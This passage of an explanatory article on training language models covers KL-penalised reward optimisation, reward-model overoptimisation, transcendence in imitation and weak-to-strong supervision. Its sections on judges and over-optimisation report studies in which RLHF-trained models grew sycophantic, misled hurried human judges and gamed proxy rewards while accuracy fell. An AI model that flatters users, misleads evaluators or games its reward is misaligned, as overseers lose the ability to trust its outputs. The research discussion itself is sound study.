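A verifiable reward, such as a unit test result, offers the same freedom without a judge. The formula for the optimum still applies, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the four-answer example, suppose the check rejects C and accepts the rest. As β shrinks, the policy approaches the starting model with C removed, which gives D about 7% of the time and averages 6.9. Multiplying the check by a discriminator's score, as VARL does, led to an average of 6.6 because D received no reward. The check alone gives the same reward to an answer worth 10 as to one worth 6, whereas comparisons can favor the better answer.

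Zeng and colleagues describe a common way to train on such rewards, called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer is scored by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes the above-average answers more probable. Because the model's answers are compared only with one another, no demonstration sets the standard.

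## What limits a model trained on comparisons

Training on comparisons doesn't limit a model to the demonstrator's quality, because the formula for the KL-penalised optimum doesn't include the demonstration distribution. The optimum depends on a reward, a starting model and a penalty weight, β, and each of these limits how good the trained model can become.

### Quality the judge cannot see

Suppose judges in the four-answer example can't tell that D (quality 10) is better than A (quality 8), so the reward model scores both at 8. With β = 2, the trained model's average quality is 7.3, compared with 7.8 when judges recognise D's full quality. D still rises from 5% of answers to 12%, because judges prefer it to B and C. But because A and D earn the same reward, the model still gives A four times as often as D, as the starting model did. Its average can't pass 8.4, however small β becomes.

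Overrating a bad answer does more harm. If judges score C (quality 1) at 9 because it sounds authoritative, the average at β = 2 is 4.5, below both the starting model's 5.1 and the demonstrator's 4.9.

Judges make many random mistakes, but these largely average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for comparison-based training with human judges.) Mistakes that most judges share do not average out. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who skimmed, trusted fluent and well-structured answers, and had trouble spotting logical contradictions.

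Many judges also like answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief. For each, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made the model endorse the mistake more often on the prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

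A model's answers can win more approval while getting worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark about marketplace products, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including unverified claims and statements that are true but give a false impression.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared human judgments with known correct answers. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the models were trained with RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output, but the output's accuracy barely changed. When the question-answering model was trained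 with one of two reward models, people accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41% before RLHF.

The training setup made this outcome likely, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) showed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never received the story, and the policy received a version cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When the policy lacks that information and the reward model can't detect the right answer, the policy can only improve its score by sounding persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, giving both models the full stories, using a newer base model and making a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

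They didn't repeat the tests with people, and the people in the original experiments did accept more wrong answers. Those experiments are still evidence that a model can learn to mislead hurried judges when its reward doesn't account for correctness, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy and the reward model both have the information they need.

### Optimising too hard

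A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it makes mistakes even if the judges make none. Suppose that once in a thousand times, the starting model gives a fifth answer, E, in place of B. E is worth 0 and judges would reject it, but it never appears in the pairs they see, and the reward model happens to score it at 12. Every other score is correct.

| Policy | Probability of E | Average reward | Average quality |
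|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.001 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.002 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.01 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.08 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.98 | 12.0 | 0.2 |

The correlation between reward and quality is 0.99 across the starting model's answers, so a test on ordinary output would show almost nothing wrong. Moderate optimisation works well, but stronger optimisation keeps raising the reward while quality collapses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case with three answers, in which the starting model gives the overrated one 2% of the time.

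Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored it.

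The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers: d · (a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues fitted it to experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

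If the learned reward is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is also normally distributed, then stronger optimisation always raises quality, though by less than it raises the reward. When quality and noise vary equally, quality rises by half as much as the reward. For quality to fall, the errors must be concentrated among the answers with the highest rewards, as with E.

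A KL penalty can limit the damage, but in the 2022 experiments it only worked like stopping early: for a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A developer still has to know how far to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of data. With M comparisons and a policy whose divergence from the starting model is at most K, they prove that

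gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers and p is the fraction of those answers that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that the qualities are independent and normally distributed.

The two terms have separate causes. A policy with a small K can't move enough probability onto the best answers. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of n normally distributed values exceeds the average by about σ · √(2 log n), which grows very slowly with n. The formula implies that K should grow roughly as log(pM) does. A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

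To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score achieved with any number of candidate answers up to 8,192. Gains proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for gains proportional to M. Gains proportional to log M explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but returns clearly diminish. √(log M) grows by only 40% when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

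Both experiments treat the gold model's judgments as correct. They measure how far a learned reward departs from its judge, and any mistakes the judge makes are an additional source of error.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4.

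In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a legal reasoning model's proxy reward, but the model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four. Its answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

### Answers the starting model rarely gives

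The KL penalty also limits how much a good but rare answer can gain. At the optimum, an answer's probability can grow by at most a factor of

exp( (its reward − the starting model's average reward) / β )

For D in the four-answer example with β = 2, this is exp(4.9/2), or about 12. D's probability actually increases about fivefold, because the other good answers also take up some of the probability.

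Training may not even get that far, because the policy can learn from an answer only after producing it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses the term "response coverage" for how often a model generates the best responses. Drawing many answers from a fixed starting model and choosing the best will eventually find a rare one. But during reinforcement learning, the answers come from the policy as it changes. Every step that makes A more common leaves less probability for D, so if D hasn't appeared early, it becomes less likely to appear later.

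Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this with a film quotation in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). A model earned a reward only if its output contained the exact words. One that produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned, and neither did models that the researchers had first trained to avoid the quotation. The threshold isn't universal, because the outcome depends partly on how many attempts a developer runs. At 0.5%, the quotation should turn up about once in 200 attempts.

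In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyze a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. They show that if the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of answers that training must score grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the model is only guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, an answer of ten tokens with ten options for each has ten billion possibilities, and if only a fully correct answer earns a reward, the model gets no hint until it finds that answer. A reward that marks each token as right or wrong reduces the search to at most 100 attempts, ten for each token.

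Clay and colleagues also found that more gradual rewards can teach a model to do something it almost never did before. For the quotation, they scored each output by how many edits it would take to turn it into the target. But computing that score requires the target, which is effectively a demonstration. Comparisons can provide gradual rewards without a demonstration if judges can tell which of two failed attempts is closer to success. People can often do this for essay drafts, but it is much harder for proofs when neither attempt contains the key idea.

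### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

Most of the comparisons discussed so far came from judges who knew more than the writers, or from a gold model that defined the right answer. On hard tasks, the people who write poor demonstrations may also be poor judges. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested how useful comparisons are in that case.

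A small language model supplied both kinds of feedback to a larger one. Ye and colleagues first trained it on half of a dataset with correct answers. It then wrote demonstrations for the other half, and a second version of the same model judged pairs of answers. They used three tasks in four settings:

| Task | Supervisor | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
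| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| Database queries (BIRD) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| Following instructions safely (SaferPaca) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

After SFT on the unreliable demonstrations, the larger models were more accurate than their supervisors on new prompts, but much less accurate than when they were trained on correct answers. Several rounds of DPO on the supervisors' comparisons then improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes reduced it.

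The alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to correct the demonstrations. Each round has four steps.

1. The developer splits the demonstrations in half and trains a separate model on each half by SFT.
2. Each model answers the prompts from the half it didn't train on.
3. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. Where it prefers the new answer, that answer replaces the demonstration, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round.
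4. The original pretrained model goes through SFT again, from scratch, on the revised demonstrations.

ILR outperformed DPO in all four settings. With Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B on mathematics, the accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, comparing new answers with demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
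| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The version of DPO in the middle row used the same kind of comparison as ILR but still declined, so the advantage came from how ILR used the judgements. Three variants of DPO designed for noisy preferences also finished below 36%.

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to a trade-off in choosing β. With a small β, the policy over-optimised for the supervisor's mistakes. A large β prevented this but kept the policy close to an SFT model that had learned the errors in the demonstrations. When an oracle that knew the correct answers made the comparisons, DPO improved on SFT, and smaller β values worked better.

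ILR uses the supervisor's judgement only to choose between two existing answers, and never optimises a policy against it. Ye and colleagues say that the demonstrations will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. This is sufficient if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones, but may not be if they are less accurate. Suppose 60% of the existing demonstrations and 30% of the new answers are correct, and the supervisor is right in 55% of the cases where exactly one is correct. Replacing every demonstration that loses its comparison would cut the dataset's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, because far more comparisons pair a correct demonstration with a wrong new answer than the reverse.

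A test with people gave similar results. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another replaced that description with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds with Llama 3 70B, ILR improved faster than DPO, although the workers seem to have been fairly reliable judges on these tasks.

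When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with new answers without consulting the supervisor, performance fell in all four settings. The comparisons therefore contained useful information that the demonstrations lacked, so the results don't support going back to uncorrected demonstrations. But optimising a policy against the comparisons may not be the best way to use that information. With unreliable judges, it was better to raise the average quality of the demonstrations and train the model to match them again. The experiments tested only DPO, however, so a separate reward model with reinforcement learning might do better.

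### When the expected gain is positive

Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for how the KL-penalised optimum changes the average of any bounded quantity. If that quantity is true quality, r, and the learned reward is r̂, the gain over the demonstrations is

J(π) − J(p_data) = [ J(π_start) − J(p_data) ] + Cov( r, e^(r̂/β) ) / E[ e^(r̂/β) ]

The covariance and the expectation E are over the starting model's answers. The first term is the starting model's lead or shortfall relative to the demonstrations, and the second is what optimisation adds. The expected gain is positive when the second term is larger than any shortfall.

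Each limit affects the second term. If judges can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, the learned reward is unrelated to quality and the covariance is zero. It is also zero if the starting model's answers are all equally bad, however good the judges are. When β is large, the term is approximately Cov(r, r̂)/β, so weak optimisation helps whenever the reward and quality are positively correlated. As β shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the answers with the highest rewards, and the term's sign depends more on whether those answers are good.

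In the example with E, the starting model's average quality is 0.2 higher than the demonstrator's. Optimisation raises it by 3.2 at β = 1 but lowers it by 0.2 at β = 0.5, which removes the lead. A developer could try to predict this by having careful judges score a sample of the starting model's answers, but a sample of 100 would miss E 90% of the time. Without E, the formula predicts an average quality of about 9.9 at β = 0.5, when the actual average is 4.9.

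## How imitators sometimes beat the people they imitate

Some models outperform their demonstrators even though they were trained only to imitate them. This doesn't contradict the limit on imitation, because each of these models violates an assumption behind it. Some don't sample their answers from the distribution they learned. Some learn from people who each answer different questions, or are asked questions that nobody in the data answered. Others copy their demonstrators imperfectly, and most of what they fail to copy is mistakes.

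### One person's lapses

The effect is older than language models. Around 1990, researchers began building automatic controllers by recording skilled operators and running a learning program on the recordings. Donald Michie, one of the pioneers, named this method behavioural cloning. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) applied it to a flight simulator.

Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing. A program called C4.5 turned each pilot's recordings into decision trees, which are series of questions about readings such as altitude and airspeed that end in a control action. The recordings were full of erratic movements and corrections after lapses of attention. To remove their influence, the researchers cut branches that contributed little, stopping only when further pruning would have made the autopilot lose control. Bain and Sammut (2001) report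 in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that the resulting rules flew very smoothly. They call this the clean-up effect and credit Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie with discovering it in 1990.

A pruned decision tree groups similar moments and chooses the most common action for the whole group. If a pilot centred the stick in 19 of 20 such moments and jerked it in the other, an autopilot using the tree always centres it. The tree is too small to represent the pilot exactly and doesn't reproduce the pilot's mix of actions, so two of the assumptions behind the ceiling on an imitator's quality don't hold.

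Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, reports that clones, models trained to imitate a human operator, had occasionally outperformed the operator in every domain studied, including cranes and aircraft. But the methods didn't reliably produce a successful clone, and the clones did poorly when the task changed. A researcher who builds many clones of uneven quality will sometimes get one that beats the operator, so these occasional wins are fairly weak evidence that cloning generally improves on the operator.

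### Always giving the likeliest answer

Low-temperature sampling does something similar for a language model. If τ is the temperature, the software changes the learned probabilities to

π_τ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the probabilities don't change. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. The table shows the results of applying the formula to a policy that perfectly matches the demonstrator in the four-answer example.

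| Temperature | A (8) | B (6) | C (1) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.0 |

The average rises from 4.9 to 6 because the model stops giving C. It stops giving A, the best demonstrated answer, even sooner because A is rarer. The model still never gives D. The gain depends on B being a decent answer. If the demonstrator gave C 50% of the time and B 30% of the time, a policy that matched the demonstrator would average 3.9, and lowering the temperature would reduce that average to 1.

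Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term transcendence, prove that a low temperature always helps when a model imitates a single expert who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. Suppose there are N possible answers, and the expert picks uniformly at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best one. The best answer then has probability 1 − ρ + ρ/N and every other answer has probability ρ/N, so the best answer is the most likely for any ρ below 1. With ten answers and ρ = 0.8, the best answer has a probability of 0.28 and each of the others has 0.08. A model that matches this expert is right 28% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always right at a temperature close to zero.

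When a model learns from several demonstrators, sampling from it at a low temperature works like a vote. A model that matches their demonstrations averages their distributions, so its most likely answer is the one with the most support across the group. Suppose two writers each give the right answer 40% of the time. The first gives one particular wrong answer the rest of the time, and the second gives a different one. In the pooled demonstrations, the right answer has a 40% share and each wrong answer has 30%. At a very low temperature, the model almost always gives the right answer, while each writer gives it only 40% of the time.

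That model has transcended its demonstrators, meaning it scores higher than the best of them, not just higher than their average. In the earlier example, where the two writers averaged 6.8 and 3.0, a model that always gives B scores 6, which is better than the pool's average of 4.9 but worse than the stronger writer.

### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 50 million parameters on game records from the chess site Lichess. One model learned only from games by players rated below 1000, another from those below 1300, and a third from those below 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game but no ratings, and the models never received the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts,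 it lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500. The first model's rating was at least 450 points above that of every player it learned from. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead scores more than 90% against the weaker one. At temperature 1, neither model surpassed the best players it learned from.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate 100 games by the first model and compared the model's moves at the two temperatures. The lower temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then lose through a blunder.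 If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one.

After about 15 moves, though, hardly any position in the data occurs twice, so the vote is rarely a literal one among players who faced the same position. The model has to treat similar positions alike, and part of its strength must come from doing that well.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were too alike. They think random errors largely explain why a player rated 1000 is weaker than one rated 1500, but not why a player rated 1500 is weaker than one rated 2000. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, but three datasets are too few to establish the cause. Another possible explanation is that a small model playing without a board can't get much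 beyond 1500, whichever games it learns from.

Voting is harder for long answers because people can express the same idea in many ways. Suppose that in the four-answer example, half of the demonstrator's B answers use one wording and half use another, while C always has the same wording. Each version of B then has a probability of 0.25, so C becomes the most likely text at 0.3. The model would always give C, the worst answer, even though B is still the most common answer when its two wordings are counted together. Chess doesn't have this problem because each move has only one standard notation.

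Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. A low temperature can only raise the probability of answers that are already common.

### Pooling what different people know

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can outperform every member of a group it imitates: denoising, selection and generalisation. They tested each one on a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which country a town lies in. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could know the facts beforehand. They trained a small language model on paragraphs of facts written by simulated experts, then tested it by having it complete a sentence about each fact.

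**Denoising** removes experts' unrelated errors by taking their most common answer. It requires experts who cover the same topics but make different mistakes. In one test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. A model trained on these experts got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer, but was only about as accurate as a single expert at temperature 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth and the other 80 are divided among many falsehoods, so the truth is usually the most common answer.

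The test needed many experts because each one's beliefs were fixed. A single expert with a false belief repeats it every time, so lowering the temperature can't remove it. One expert is enough only when the expert's mistakes vary from one answer to the next, as in the proof by Zhang and colleagues.

**Selection** requires experts to write more about the topics they know. In the earlier example of a lawyer and a chemist, suppose the lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of chemistry questions correctly, and the chemist does the reverse. Across both subjects, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own subject, a model trained to match their answers is right 78% of the time in each subject (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%), so it beats both people without any change of temperature. If each wrote half the answers in both subjects, the model would be right only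 60% of the time.

For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a matched model can beat both only if

E[ (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) ] > 0

Here r_a and r_b are the average quality of each expert's answers to a prompt, g_a and g_b are the experts' shares of the demonstrations for it, and E is the average over the test prompts. The better expert on a prompt must therefore tend to be the one who answers it more often, but this isn't enough for the model to beat both experts. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote most of the answers, the expression would be positive, but the model still couldn't beat the lawyer.

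The model can outperform the best expert because the experts don't answer the same prompts equally often, but it still only matches the average quality of the recorded answers.

In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics. Each expert knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts, and a setting controlled how closely they kept to topics they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy was higher when experts kept more closely to topics they knew.

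A model can sometimes beat the people it imitates by generalising, which lets it answer questions that no expert can answer alone. One person may know who wrote a song, and another may know where that songwriter was born. A model that has learned both facts might say where the song's writer was born, although nobody in the data did. Such questions break the assumption that test prompts resemble training prompts. The model must also learn how facts combine, which is more likely when the training data contains many varied combinations.

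To test this, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each within one expert's knowledge. They then asked it about combinations that no single expert knew. The model got 34% right, compared with about 20% for guesses based on simple patterns, such as the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised the score to more than 60%, because each step was then a question some expert could answer.

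### Failing to learn the teacher's mistakes

A model can also beat its demonstrator by failing to copy the demonstrator's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied what would happen if people had to supervise models more capable than themselves. It used weak models in place of people to supervise strong models.

1. A small model trains on correct labels and becomes the supervisor.
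2. The supervisor labels new examples, making some mistakes.
3. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on the supervisor's labels.
4. For comparison, a copy of the large model trains on correct labels.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor)

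If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every test, but by very different amounts. On 22 language classification tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered from almost zero to over 40%. In predicting which chatbot answer people preferred, they usually recovered about 10%.

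The student's extra ability comes from pretraining. A large model may already be able to distinguish positive sentences from negative ones, so the labels only need to indicate that this is the task. But the training objective still rewards copying the supervisor exactly, and Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data the student should do so, which would leave it no better than the supervisor. The gains therefore depend on having limited demonstrations and on training that doesn't produce an exact copy.

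There were signs that the students were coming to match their supervisors. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. The students also often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student has copied its mistakes on at least 10% of examples.

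Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also tried an extra loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term also changed the objective, so matching the supervisor exactly was no longer optimal.

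Later theory explains when a student should fail to learn its teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. In a simple version, error is the squared distance from the truth on a plane. The teacher is three units to the right of the truth and four units above it, so its error is 25. The student can represent only points on the horizontal line through the truth. Its closest match to the teacher is three units to the right of the truth, with an error of 9. The improvement of 16 equals the squared distance between student and teacher.

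The student improves because the line it is confined to passes through the truth. It can't represent the vertical part of the teacher's error, so it drops that part and copies the rest. If the teacher's whole error lay along the line, the student would copy all of it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to a wider range of students and find that more decisive predictions can help the student beat its teacher, which fits the success of the confidence term.

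Even a student no more capable than its teacher can outperform it if it gets the right amount of data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies this in linear regression, where both models fit a weighted sum of the inputs. The student learns too little if it has too few of the teacher's labels and copies the teacher's noise if it has too many, but in between it can pick up more of the useful signal than of the noise. The paper cites a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which also found that beyond some point, more labels from the teacher eliminated the student's advantage.

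Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse image-recognition networks and find that, with plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. The student's gain over the teacher can be large in some idealised cases. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derive conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

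*Trust Functions* (2026) discards the teacher's labels that seem least trustworthy before training the student. On knowledge questions, mathematics problems and chess puzzles, the students did about as well as students trained on correct labels. Each student could then become the next teacher, which led to further gains. Much of the improvement comes from the filter, as it does whenever a developer discards poor demonstrations.

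### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voting fails completely if the demonstrators share a mistake and make it more often than they give the right answer. If the two writers who are each right 40% of the time gave the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, a matched model would still be right 40% of the time at temperature 1, but it would always be wrong at a very low temperature.

Selection can overcome a common misconception if some people know the truth and the others rarely write about the subject. Suppose one person in ten knows a fact and always writes about it, while the other nine share a false belief. If each of the nine writes about it one time in five, the false version appears 1.8 times for every correct statement and wins the vote. If they write about it one time in twenty, the correct version wins by more than two to one. But if all ten hold the false belief, the data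 contains no correct answer to select.

A model can work out an answer that everyone gets wrong if the facts it needs are correct. Suppose everyone knows who wrote a song and where that person was born, but nobody has connected the two facts, and everyone would guess the wrong town if asked. A model that combines the facts can give the right answer, but if the demonstrations include the wrong guess, training teaches the model to repeat it. If everyone is wrong about who wrote the song, the model will infer the wrong birthplace. The experiment by Abreu and colleagues didn't test the effect of shared mistakes, because its experts wrote only true statements.

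Weak-to-strong gains depend on how easily the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels the mood of film reviews and gets 20% of them wrong. If the errors have no pattern the student can detect, the student will probably learn the right rule and ignore the errors. But if the supervisor mislabels every review containing the word "not", the student can easily learn that habit too. Burns and colleagues found that students improved more on their supervisors when the errors were harder to imitate, though the confidence term could help even with errors that were easy to imitate.

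A mistake that all demonstrators share is likely to be easy for a student to learn, because it appears consistently in the data. The student can then avoid it only by using knowledge from outside the demonstrations, usually from pretraining. But the human writing used to pretrain language models contains many of the same misconceptions. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human behaviour so well that they copy human errors more readily than the students in their experiments copied the errors of small models. If so, those experiments overstate how far a model would correct its human teachers.

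## How to infer a better target from demonstrations alone

A developer who has only demonstrations can try to infer the demonstrator's goal, then train a model to pursue it. For example, someone who sees a player's darts land on every side of the bullseye can guess that the player was aiming for it, and a steadier player could hit it more often. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It always requires an assumption about how the demonstrator goes wrong, and IRL methods differ mainly in that assumption.

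### A noisily rational demonstrator

The most common assumption is that the demonstrator gives better answers more often, but not every time:

p_data(y|x) ∝ exp( r(x,y)/β )

Here β measures the demonstrator's carelessness. When β is close to zero, the demonstrator almost always gives the best answer, and when β is very large, the choice is nearly random. Researchers call such a demonstrator noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Taking logarithms recovers the reward:

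r(x,y) = β · log p_data(y|x) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, and β changes only the scale, so the developer can rank the answers without knowing either.

A policy can then optimize the recovered reward more consistently than the demonstrator did. Suppose a noisily rational demonstrator with β = 10 chooses among the four answers of the running example. It would give D 35% of the time, A 28%, B 23% and C 14%, for an average quality of 7.2. The logarithms of these probabilities rank the answers correctly, and a policy that used the same choice rule with β = 2 would average 9.1.

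But the demonstrator in the running example isn't noisily rational. The table shows the reward that the formula infers with β = 1.

| Answer | True quality | Demonstrator's probability | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| D | 10 | 0 | −∞ |

The inferred reward ranks B above C above A, with D last, because the formula uses frequency as its measure of quality. A policy that maximised this reward would always give B and beat the demonstrator, as low-temperature sampling does. The two methods are identical here, because optimising the inferred reward with a smaller β′ gives π ∝ p_data^(β/β′), which is the low-temperature formula with τ = β′/β.

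IRL can do more than this when the reward is a general rule instead of a separate score for each answer. Suppose a video game player usually moves towards coins and away from enemies, but often makes mistakes. A reward for coins and a penalty for enemies would explain most of the player's moves, and a planner could use that reward and penalty to find routes the player never took.

### Why behaviour can't separate aims from errors

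In the running example, C is a mistake, but nothing in the demonstrations marks it as one. Someone who prefers C to A would produce the same frequencies as someone who wants the best answer but often chooses C by mistake and has never thought of D. Both explanations predict the same data, so we can't tell which is right by collecting more demonstrations.

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. So even if a developer knew exactly what someone would do in every situation, every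 possible reward would still fit.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
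- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and never makes a mistake.
- The person hates the actions they take, and always chooses what they like least.

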